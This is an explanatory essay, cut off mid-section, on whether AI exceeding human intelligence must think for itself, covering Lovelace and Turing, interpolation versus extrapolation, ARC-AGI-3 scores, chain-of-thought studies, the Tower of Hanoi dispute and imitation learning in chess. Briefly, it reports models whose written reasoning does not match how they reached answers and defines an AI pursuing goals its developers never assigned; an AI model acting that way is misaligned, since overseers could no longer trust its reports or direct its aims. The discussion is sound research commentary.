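# Would AI that surpasses human intelligence have to think for itself?

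## What does it mean for a machine to think for itself?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do work that would otherwise take human thought. The best-known AI systems today are language models, programs that learned to write and do many other tasks from enormous amounts of human text. Some observers expect such systems to surpass human intelligence simply by building on the data and tools people give them. Others think that a machine trained on human work can at best rearrange it, and would have to think for itself to go further. People who fear computer overlords usually have a machine that thinks for itself in mind, as do those who offer reassurance that no such machine is coming.

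The disagreement is older than the electronic computer, and in the course of it "think for itself" has meant at least four different things.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that would have taken its instructions from punched cards, as some looms of the day did. He never finished it. In 1843 Ada Lovelace translated an article about the engine and added long notes. In *Notes by the Translator*, she warned against exaggerating its powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do and could follow a mathematical analysis, but it could not anticipate a mathematical truth.

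Lovelace was more optimistic about the machine than that passage alone suggests. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only extend tables whose starting values "a human head" had already worked out. The Analytical Engine needed only the sequence of operations, even if nobody had carried them out before, so she thought it might deliver results that people could not reach in practice. She cited about 295 coefficients for irregularities in the Moon's motion. Astronomers' calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of them and differed even over the sign of fourteen. The engine would eliminate errors of computation. It might also compose elaborate music, if someone could express the relations between notes as operations.

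Lovelace accepted that the Analytical Engine could produce new results. She noted that people could give it formulae invented at random and get numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she expected little from this beyond "philosophical amusement". But she denied that the engine could play any part in finding the method or recognizing what was worth computing.

A century later, Lovelace's words entered a British debate about the first electronic computers. Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of a universal computing machine in 1936, told the London *Times* in 1949 that research would find out to what extent the machine "could think for itself", according to *The Turing Test, 1950* in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook. Gonçalves writes in *Lady Lovelace's Objection* that Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, valued computers for their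 speed and had in mind uses in physics, logistics, energy and warfare. Turing stressed that computers might outperform people intellectually, and Hartree used Lovelace's notes to play that down.

In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, Hartree described programs that alter their own instructions as they run. He told listeners not to conclude that such a machine was "thinking for itself", because a programmer had thought out every alteration beforehand. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) quotes the transcript, in which Hartree attributes to Lovelace the claim that the machine can "only" do what we know how to order it to do. Turing had pointed out in a footnote the year before that Lovelace did not write "only", though he admitted in his own broadcast that the rest of her passage tempts one to add it.

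Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, offered several replies to Lovelace, some stronger than others. In response to the complaint that a machine never does anything really new, he asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from what they were taught or follow from well-known principles. This doesn't prove that machines are original, but anyone who denies that they are has to name a standard of originality that people would meet.

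He also reported that machines surprised him very often, largely because he worked out what to expect of them too hastily or not at all. He expected critics to answer that such surprises came from a creative act in his own mind and earned the machine no credit. He thought the view that machines cannot surprise anyone rested on a mistaken assumption, to which philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone, that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Since nobody does, people can learn new things from the "mere working out of consequences" from data and general principles.

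The point about consequences is much better than the point about surprise, because surprise is easy to produce. Elsewhere in the same paper, Turing mentions a small program of his on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its replies. Perhaps nobody could have, but the program discovered nothing. By the time of his 1951 broadcast, which Jones also quotes, Turing had a stricter criterion. He would say that a machine had originated something if its program did something *interesting* that its makers had not anticipated.

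Turing's most consequential reply was that a machine need not run on a fixed table of instructions. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, sees this as the main break with the theory of 1936, because the later machine could learn new skills. Turing proposed to build something like a child's mind and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments, which he defined without reference to feelings. A reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes them less likely. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, and Turing observed that this makes it strange to claim that the machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He acknowledged that he had no very convincing positive arguments and wrote that the proper support would have to come from building the machines.

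### How a current system comes by its abilities

People have since built them in a way that partly resembles what Turing proposed. Four ingredients matter here, and people contribute differently to each.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a network containing billions of adjustable numbers on a very large body of text, mostly written by people. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every possible next fragment of a word). If it gave the word that actually follows a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one hundredth. An automatic procedure then shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the process repeats across trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues whatever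 text it receives. People supply the scoring rule and almost everything the base model learns from, but the rules inside the network form during training, and people mostly don't know what they are.

A base model is awkward to use because the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore train it further, first on example answers written by people and then with reinforcement learning, in which the system makes attempts and the training procedure adjusts it towards whatever scores well. Sometimes the score comes from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a program that checks whether an answer is right, such as a set of software tests. Here people supply the problems and the standard of success, but the system can reach a solution in a way that no person showed it. A growing share of recent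 improvement comes from work after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international assessment.

Turing argued that a learning machine would need other channels of communication besides rewards and punishments. If a teacher has no other channel, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed, roughly, the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. Pretraining is one such additional channel, and it carries a great deal of information. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the system has already learned a great deal of what people have written about how to solve problems, so it can learn from being told only whether an answer is right or wrong.

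The third ingredient is reasoning written out before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, describes systems that use extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering, which has particularly improved their results in mathematics, coding and science. The system produces these steps itself once a person asks a question, but it learned how to produce them from human examples and from problems that people set.

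Finally, developers connect the model to tools, such as a search engine, a computer on which it can run programs, or a proof checker, which verifies each step of a mathematical argument. When the model requests an action, the software around it carries out the request and feeds the result back in as more text. A system that takes a series of such actions towards a goal counts as an agent. People build the tools and decide which ones the system may use, but they don't supply everything the tools return. A search brings back more human writing, while a newly written program may output a fact that no person has ever recorded.

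In a lecture of about 1951, which Gonçalves quotes, Turing warned that someone could arrange a machine's experiences so that its structure grew into a form intended from the start. He said this would be cheating, almost like having "a man inside the machine". Language models don't fit this description exactly, because nobody designs the structure that training produces. But his underlying concern applies to them more strongly, because so much of their training data consists of other people's answers.

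### Four senses of "thinking for itself"

The phrase "think for itself" covers four abilities that people tend to have together but machines can have separately. None of them requires consciousness, so they can be discussed without settling whether machines have experiences.

Originality means producing true or useful results that were not in the training data. A home cook shows originality when she invents a good dish that appears in none of her cookbooks. The requirement that results be true or useful excludes Turing's number program, whose replies were unpredictable but useless. An entirely routine method can still produce an original result.

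Thinking for oneself means checking information and rejecting it when it is wrong, as a pharmacist does when she receives a prescription for ten times the normal dose and calls the doctor instead of filling it. A system trained on human text would show this kind of judgement if it could correct an error that most of its sources share. It would need to contradict its sources only where they are mistaken, which is harder than simply contradicting them, since any faulty program can do that.

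Self-direction means choosing one's own problems and the steps towards solving them. For example, a gardener hired to "do something about the lawn" might decide that the real trouble is the drain and dig there first, though the owner still sets the purpose. Self-direction comes in degrees, because a system may choose its steps freely while a person picks every problem.

The last of the four, own goals, means pursuing ends that nobody assigned, as a child does when sent out with money for milk and comes home with sweets. The definition doesn't require a machine to have free will. A system would meet it if training left it with a tendency to pursue something its developers never asked for, whether or not they noticed.

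A machine can think for itself in one sense but not in others. A chess program is original, because games soon reach positions that no earlier game contained, and there it finds strong moves that it could not have copied from any record. But it did not decide to play chess, and its only goal is the win that its makers specified. A proof checker has a narrow kind of independent judgement. It rejects a faulty step even in a respected textbook, but it never proposes a theorem of its own. A robot vacuum cleaner chooses its own route around the furniture but makes no discoveries of interest to people. A cat has many goals that nobody assigned to it, but it is not good at mathematics.

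Once these senses are separated, the 1951 disagreement between Hartree and Turing looks less like a flat contradiction. Hartree was denying self-direction, because someone else had worked out the steps. Turing was asserting originality, because the result was interesting and its makers had not foreseen it. Both could be true of the same program. Max Newman, the Manchester mathematician who spoke between them in the BBC series, took a middle position. He accepted that a computer obeys its instructions only as a train obeys the points, but said it was not difficult to write programs so complex that their own author could not predict their course. He therefore received Lovelace's dictum "with some reserve".

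The statistician I. J. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, suggested that a machine would probably go from intellectual inferior to superior when it could do its own programming. Language models now write programs routinely, so either they have already passed this threshold or "its own programming" has to mean more than writing code. If it means something like deciding which program is worth writing, the threshold becomes a test of self-direction.

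### Superhuman at what?

In this report, "superhuman" means better than the best people at a task. Whether an AI surpasses human intelligence depends on how many tasks it is superhuman at and how many people it is compared with.

Machines surpassed people at individual tasks long ago. Pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic, and chess programs are superhuman at chess. Lovelace's engine might have been superhuman at computing lunar coefficients if Babbage had built it. She could say so in the same notes in which she denied that it could originate anything. So a machine can outperform people at some tasks without thinking for itself in any of the four senses, just by following steps that people laid down quickly and accurately.

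Being superhuman at most tasks is a far larger claim than being superhuman at one. A person who is brilliant at mathematics can normally also count the chairs in a room, but a machine that excels at the first may fail at the second. The news summary in heise online describes general-purpose systems that excel in complex settings but still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects or reasoning about physical space. Any list of such failures soon goes out of date, but such unevenness makes it risky to infer from a spectacular result in one field that a system outperforms people in general.

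The most demanding comparison is with everything people achieve together, using their libraries, instruments, institutions and arguments. A system could beat every living mathematician in a contest and still discover less than the whole profession does in ten years. Developers might close that gap by running thousands of copies of the system at once. This comparison matters most for the larger hopes and fears about AI. It is also the one in which a machine that only repeated existing knowledge would seem to have least to offer, because humanity already has that knowledge.

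### Thinking or merely extrapolating

There are reasons to doubt the common view that a machine either thinks for itself or merely extrapolates from what people gave it. Extrapolation loosely means prediction beyond the known examples, though researchers dispute exactly what counts.

An agent could choose its own problems and pursue its own goals even if all its conclusions were extrapolated from human data. Extrapolation is how a system gets from its data to a result, whereas goals concern what the result is for, and self-direction concerns who picked the problem. A system could also produce startling theorems on request without wanting anything.

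The contrast is doubtful even for originality. Turing's remark about consequences applies here. The axioms of arithmetic fit on a postcard, and mathematicians are still working out what follows from them. Lovelace similarly wrote that the combinations that must follow from a few fundamental relations are unlimited in variety and extent. If that is right, a machine that only extended what it had received might still find things that no person has found. Systems also now receive more than existing data. When a checker evaluates a system's new attempt, the system receives a result that was not in any library.

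A sceptic can reasonably reply that nearly all of these unlimited consequences are worthless, like the numbers that Lovelace's arbitrary formulae would have produced, so someone has to see which are worth having. Turing granted this. He wrote that the rules permit a very large number of steps at each stage of a logical argument, and that the choice among them separates "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", since both may be sound. The sceptic can add that some advances did not follow from accepted premises, because they began when somebody gave a premise up. That would take independent judgement as well as originality.

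Turing thought a machine might learn to make even these choices, some from authority and some by generalising from its own experience. Definitions cannot settle whether machines that learn from human data do learn to make them, or how far beyond that data this ability takes them.

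## Does a model's ability end where its training data end?

People who doubt that AI will surpass human intelligence often say that a trained model can only interpolate, meaning that it fills the gaps between examples it has seen and breaks down on questions beyond them. If so, a model's originality is limited by its data. Researchers have tried to state this claim mathematically. On the usual definition it is false, but the reason should not reassure anyone who hopes for superhuman machines.

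### Inside and outside the data

Suppose a baker records the oven temperature and baking time of every loaf, and how each one turned out. She could mark each loaf with a pin on a board, with temperature along one edge and time along the other, and stretch a rubber band around the pins. The area inside the band is the convex hull of her data. When she predicts how a new loaf will turn out, she is interpolating if its temperature and time fall inside the band and extrapolating if they fall outside.

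The convex hull can be defined exactly for any number of measurements. Each training example *x*ᵢ gets a weight *α*ᵢ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The weighted sum *x* = Σ *α*ᵢ*x*ᵢ is a mixture of the examples, and the convex hull is the set of all such mixtures. Two examples give the line segment between them, and three give a triangle. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives this definition and reports finding no earlier one in the machine learning literature.

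Most data have far more than two dimensions. Even a tiny greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784, one for the brightness of each pixel. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that above about 100 dimensions, even an ordinary new case almost never lands inside the hull of the training data.

The reason is that a new point lies outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of its measurements is higher than the same sum for every training example. With two measurements, there aren't many ways to set such a record. The baker's new loaf might be the hottest yet, the longest in the oven, or the highest on some combination of the two. With a hundred measurements, there are so many possible combinations that practically every loaf sets a record on one of them.

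If you shrink a ball to nine tenths of its radius, it keeps 0.9 to the power *d* of its volume, where *d* is the number of dimensions. That is 73% in three dimensions but about 0.003% in 100, so nearly all the points in a 100-dimensional ball lie close to the surface, with few points farther out to surround them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* points out that a model of data with many dimensions therefore has to extrapolate even when the new cases come from exactly the same source as the old ones.

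### How much data would it take?

Balestriero and colleagues support their argument with a theorem they credit to the mathematicians Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi. It concerns *N* points drawn uniformly at random from a *d*-dimensional ball, and one more point drawn the same way. As Balestriero and colleagues state it, the probability that the new point falls inside the hull of the others goes to 1 as *d* grows if *N* is greater than 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and to 0 if *N* is smaller. In 100 dimensions, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion points.

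The figure of eleven trillion is much too low, though it might seem within reach because developers now train language models on trillions of words. It comes from a threshold of around 2^(*d*/2), the sample size beyond which a few points start to fall inside the hull of all the rest. Any particular new point will still almost certainly fall outside. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives the relevant threshold, which it attributes to the mathematician Peter Pivovarov. The hull fills most of the ball only when *N* reaches roughly *d*^(*d*/2). For 100 dimensions that is 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Both formulas describe what happens as *d* grows without limit, so the values at 100 are only illustrations, but the correction makes the original argument a good deal stronger.

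Real data don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested collections of images. In one test they used a network trained to recognise photographs, which describes each image internally with 512 numbers. They kept a random selection of those numbers and measured what share of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, lay inside the hull of a million training photographs. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

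They conclude that the models people already use are extrapolating, and that since some of these models outperform people at their tasks, extrapolation can't be much of a handicap. This refutes the claim that a model can only interpolate, if "interpolate" has its standard meaning, but it doesn't address what worries people about the limits of training data. If we make one corner pixel of a cat photograph from the training set brighter than that pixel was in any training photograph, the new photograph is outside the hull, yet any decent classifier will still label it a cat. The theorem shows that leaving the hull is easy and usually harmless, but it doesn't show how far a model can go.

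### The same network, measured differently

Counting raw measurements may also exaggerate how varied the data are. If the baker fitted her oven with a hundred dials that all depended only on temperature and time, she would have a hundred numbers for each loaf, but the loaves would still differ in only two ways. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) makes this objection in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He thinks one should look for the few underlying dimensions and draw the hull in those.

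This matters because those dimensions may be curved. A car on a mountain road can be between two villages along the road but far from the straight line between them on the map. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They tested data that lay along a single winding curve and found that they still needed exponentially many points, because a hull consists of straight-line mixtures and so depends on the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. Bonnasse-Gahot doesn't dispute that result, but he denies that the flat space is the right one for judging whether new data lie between the training examples.

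To find the underlying dimensions, Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, with 128 units in the last layer before the output. He then trained another network to compress those units' activities into a few numbers and reconstruct the activities from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In this smaller space, the great majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images, and the better networks needed fewer dimensions.

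So whether a network extrapolates depends on which space the researcher measures it in, which is a good reason to stop arguing about the word. Neither paper finds that the hull predicts performance. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to a training example predicts it better. The nearer a test image was to something in the training set, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly, and this pattern was stronger in the better networks. He links this to what the AI researcher François Chollet calls local generalization, in which a model handles cases near those it has seen and gets worse with distance, with no sudden drop at the edge of the hull.

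These were small image classifiers, so the result doesn't automatically transfer to a language model that has read much of the internet. But it gives the sceptic a more defensible claim, that a model's reliability fades with distance from its training examples. It also suggests how a model might get round the problem, because distance depends on the space in which it is measured. Two proofs that look quite different on the page may have the same structure, and a network that has learned to represent that structure will place them close together.

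### Directions in which the data never varied

The baker's board cannot show one kind of novelty. She has always used wheat flour, so the board has no direction for flour, and no position on it corresponds to a rye loaf. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) argues that predicting how such a loaf would turn out takes a third kind of generalisation, alongside interpolation and extrapolation.

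Ord's definition requires one change to the recipe for the convex hull. The weights must still add up to 1, but they may now be negative or larger than 1, so the mixtures can extend beyond the examples, though only in directions set by the examples. Two points then give an entire line instead of a segment, and three give an entire plane. This larger set is the affine hull. He defines interpolation as predicting inside the convex hull, extrapolation as predicting outside it but within the affine hull, and hyperpolation as predicting outside the affine hull. Balestriero and colleagues would call the last two extrapolation.

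Hyperpolation sounds hopeless, since the data contain nothing about the new direction. Ord shows that it sometimes works. Suppose that scientists observe a wavy curve along a line and eventually discover its formula:

*f*(*x*) = cos √(*x*² + 400)

The formula fits, but 400 is a strange number to find in a law of nature. If we replace it with *y*², the expression under the root becomes *x*² + *y*², which is the square of the distance from a central point. The formula for the whole surface is then cos *r*, where *r* is that distance. It describes the ripples around a pebble dropped into a pool. The original curve is a slice through those ripples along a straight line 20 units from the centre, and the 400 is 20², so it depends only on where the slice was taken.

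Ord's other example is a lamp that throws a patch of light on a wall. The edge of the patch is a hyperbola, for instance *f*(*x*) = √(*x*² + 1). Someone who recognises the curve as a slice through a cone of light can tell whether a sheet of paper held up in the middle of the room would be lit, even though all the data came from the wall.

In both examples the whole is simpler than the slice, which makes the guess reasonable but doesn't make it correct. Infinitely many surfaces contain the same curve, and even a scientist who correctly guesses that the curve comes from ripples can't tell from it alone which side of the line the pebble fell on. Ord adds that hyperpolation is much easier when the data cut across the hidden structure. The line through the ripples meets many circles at many angles, which is evidence that the angle doesn't matter. But the baker can't learn about rye from her records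 of temperatures and times, so she'll have to ask another baker or bake a rye loaf herself.

People seem able to make such leaps. Ord cites a 2012 psychology experiment in which they did, though the leaps went by another name. He suspected that AI systems mostly could not, and linked this to a lack of fundamental creativity, pointing out that general-purpose models had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. That was fair in 2024, but it is no longer true. He also ran no tests, and left it to others to find out, among other questions, whether any existing type of network could recover the ripple or the cone.

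Ord did notice an awkward counterexample. A photograph records a single moment, so its pixels never vary along the dimension of time, and turning it into a film is hyperpolation. Video generators could already do this when he wrote. Given a still of a steam train, one of them moved the train plausibly along the track. It had learned from many film clips how a first frame leads to the next ones, so although it was hyperpolating from the photograph, it was probably doing something much more ordinary relative to its training clips.

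I take this to weaken the sceptical argument considerably, because language models are in a similar position.

A model that has read how thousands of scientists added a missing variable to a problem may have learned to do this as a pattern, which it can then apply to a problem whose own data contain no hint of it. The remaining worry is about directions that no one has written about, which are therefore hard to list.

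Evolution found such directions without any data set. Three billion years ago all life was single-celled, and no organism contained the design for an eye or a wing. Ord explains that random mutation can produce organisms quite unlike any that exist, through small steps that the environment tests one by one. Those tests supply information that the existing organisms lack. This doesn't establish how far an AI system can get by similar trial and error.

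### Learning an unfamiliar task

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) focuses on how a system acquired a skill rather than how far the skill lies from the training data. It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough examples. If two people play chess equally well, but one started last month and the other has played for thirty years, the newer player has shown more intelligence by this measure.

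ARC-AGI-3, a test from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, applies this idea. It puts a system into small game-like environments without instructions, and the system must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that this successor scored 30.16%. In September it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparison.

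Scores on this test rose enough between March and September that sceptics can no longer cite it as proof that language models cannot learn anything truly unfamiliar. But the scores measure only skill, and Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for how much experience went into acquiring that skill. Developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from practice on similar games and how much from a better ability to learn new ones.

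The score also depends on the software around the model. On the same day in September, the foundation ran GPT-6 Astra with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game, and it scored 99.9%. Much of what looked like an inability to learn the games may therefore have been difficulty keeping track of them, which people can fix with better tools.

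### Working answers out or recalling them

Researchers can get around the secrecy about training data by training their own models. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to test whether a model that writes out its reasoning is working out the answer or imitating reasoning it has seen.

The researchers built an artificial task using strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each training example showed two operations applied in a row, with the intermediate result written out. The researchers then tested the models on new sequences of operations.

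When the models had trained on the combination being tested, they got the whole chain right 100% of the time. In another test, the training examples applied the alphabet shift twice or mixed the two operations in either order, and the models then had to move the first letter twice. They got only 0.01% right, even though their training had included both operations. When the test required an operation that was missing from their training, they got none right. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to produce four.

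The mistakes are more revealing than the scores, because they suggest that a model's written reasoning can have little to do with its answer. In the test with 0.01% correct answers, the reasoning matched the expected steps every time, but almost all the answers were wrong. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the operations in one order and tested it on the reverse order, it got every answer right even though all its written reasoning was wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could repeat the steps it had learned and still reach the right answer.

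Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem that limits a model's average error on new cases. With high probability, that error is at most the training error plus 2*B*Δ, plus a small term that shrinks as the training set grows. Here *B* is the largest possible error on any one case, and Δ measures how different the new cases are from the training cases, from 0 if they come from the same distribution to 1 if the two have no overlap. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least *B*, which the error can't exceed anyway. So the theorem guarantees that a model will do well close to its training data, but it doesn't imply that a model must do badly far away, and the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

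It is unclear how far these results apply to today's leading models. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion adjustable numbers. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they gave further training to two existing models, Llama 3 with 8 billion and Qwen3 with 14 billion, but both are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Training on only two operations in a few pairings also does little to favour a general rule, since memorising the pairings works just as well. The team acknowledges that its artificial world may not capture the richness of natural language. The failure was also easy to repair, as the models quickly learned to handle the unseen kind of example when about 15 were added to every 100,000. A sceptic could call this a patch, but it could equally mean that the models were very close to the general rule and needed only a few examples that required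 it.

### The quarrel over the Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested much larger models. They began with results from AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but the models did worse, possibly because the older problems had leaked into the models' training data.

To avoid such leaks, the team used four puzzles whose difficulty it could adjust. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. The team compared models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with versions that answer directly.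 Each model made 25 attempts at each level of difficulty.

On easy puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better. On moderately hard puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, neither kind solved any. Shojaee and colleagues also found that as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them an explicit method did not prevent the failure. The team concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

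Within days, Lawsen (2025) criticized the design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote. His best point is about the river-crossing puzzle, where pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple team tested such cases and counted every one as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later re-examination of the two puzzles, makes the same criticism, and the results from the unsolvable cases should be thrown out.

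The Tower of Hanoi results are less clear-cut. Lawsen estimates that writing each move takes about ten tokens (fragments of words). Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, or about 328,000 tokens, and the models were limited to 64,000, so they could not have written out the solution however well they understood the puzzle. But he concedes that most models failed before reaching nine discs, where the solution needs only about 5,000 tokens. He suggests that they cut their answers short to avoid excessive length, and quotes one model's output that gives this reason.

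Simple slips could also explain some of the failures. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets all *T* tokens right with probability *p* to the power *T*. At 99.9% per token, it would complete the eight-disc puzzle perfectly only about 8% of the time. Lawsen objects that this kind of calculation assumes a model can't adapt to its own limits. Still, most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake somewhere if they did all 255 moves in their heads.

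Lawsen then removed the limit on length by asking several models to write a program that would solve the fifteen-disc puzzle, instead of listing the moves. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he admits that he couldn't afford enough trials to be statistically confident. A bigger problem is that the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model could easily produce it from memory, whereas the list of moves was hard to produce that way.

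Newer models have replaced all the ones in this dispute, so the specific breaking points are out of date. The dispute still shows that both failures and passes can mislead, because a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its reasoning ability or pass it without reasoning.

An older study points the same way. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 collections of language tasks. On ten of them, at least one model did better than people at producing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a list. In one summarising task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong options were plainly off the subject, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. At least in these models, which are also long out of date, independent judgement lagged behind the ability to produce good answers.

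### Where the reasoning comes from

Another approach is to trace a model's answers back to its training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) estimated which pretraining documents most influenced a model's answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems. The influential documents for factual questions often contained the answer. Those for mathematical problems usually didn't, but tended to demonstrate a procedure, for example with a formula or a piece of code. The same documents often influenced answers to many different problems of the same type.

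The mathematics was simple and the models were those of 2024, but the finding suggests that a model can use both recall and reasoning on the same problem. A schoolchild who multiplies two long numbers recalls the method and works out the answer. If language models work similarly, the limits of their ability depend mainly on which procedures are in their training data, and much less on which answers are. A procedure written down for one purpose can be useful for many problems its author never tried it on.

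## Can a system trained to imitate people outdo them?

A model that has learned people's methods can apply them to new problems, but it seems it should do so no better than people do, because pretraining rewards it for matching what people wrote rather than improving on it.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a model trained to imitate experts can't outdo the best of them. Suppose that several experts answer the same questions, that each supplies an equal share of the answers to every question, and that a model learns from unlimited data. The model that minimises the pretraining penalty gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do on average. Its expected score is therefore the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. If three students would get 40, 50 and 60 on an exam, their perfect imitator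 would get 50 on average, which is less than the best student's 60.

Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model outperforms every person whose data it learned from. They show that a small change in how the model picks its answers can be enough to produce it.

### Amateur chess

The team trained small networks on games from Lichess, a free chess website. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500, all amateur ratings. The networks learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Nobody told them the rules, showed them the board or gave them the players' ratings. The team then rated each network by playing it 300 times against the chess program Stockfish. A network lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

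The networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when the researchers turned down a setting called temperature.

The software around a model draws each word or move from the probabilities that the model gives, as in a lottery where some numbers have more tickets. Temperature changes how many tickets each possibility gets. The software raises every probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

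*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour whatever was already most likely, and close to zero the software almost always picks it.

Suppose that chess players in some position choose the best of three moves 50% of the time and the other two 30% and 20% of the time. At temperature 0.5, we square these shares to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the network plays the best move 0.25/0.38, or about 66%, of the time. At temperature 0.1, we raise the shares to the tenth power, and the network plays the best move more than 99% of the time. It now plays much better than the people it copied, without having learned anything new about chess.

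Low temperature works like a majority vote. A weak player may play sensibly for twenty moves and then give away a rook, but different players make different blunders, so those who blunder in any one position are usually a minority. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. On average, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points. The network capped at 1000 still chose the move Stockfish ranked best only about 30% of the time, up from 23%.

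The vote can also favor a bad move. Suppose 30% of players find the best move, while half grab a pawn and lose their queen for it. At temperature 0.5, the network plays the best move about 24% of the time. At 0.1, it plays the best move less than 1% of the time and almost always takes the pawn.

Something similar may explain why the network capped at 1500 did not beat its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, so a vote can remove the mistakes. But a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 by more than random mistakes. If players rated 1500 share the same gaps in understanding, a vote can't correct the resulting mistakes. In support, the team found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the data sets with higher caps.

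That is suggestive, but it rests on three data sets. The networks capped at 1000 and 1300 reached about the same rating, although the second learned from better players, so perhaps networks of this size can't get much better without seeing the board. None of them came near the best human players. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

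### Three ways to use a crowd

Voting on chess moves works only if the voters face the same positions and make different mistakes. Most human knowledge isn't like that, since a lawyer and a doctor rarely answer the same questions. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes three ways for a model to outdo its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation.

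To test them, the team built an imaginary world by taking a large network of real facts, such as who was born where, and replacing the names with invented ones. This ensured that no model could have been trained on the facts before. They then simulated experts who each knew part of this world, had them write paragraphs about it, and trained language models on the paragraphs.

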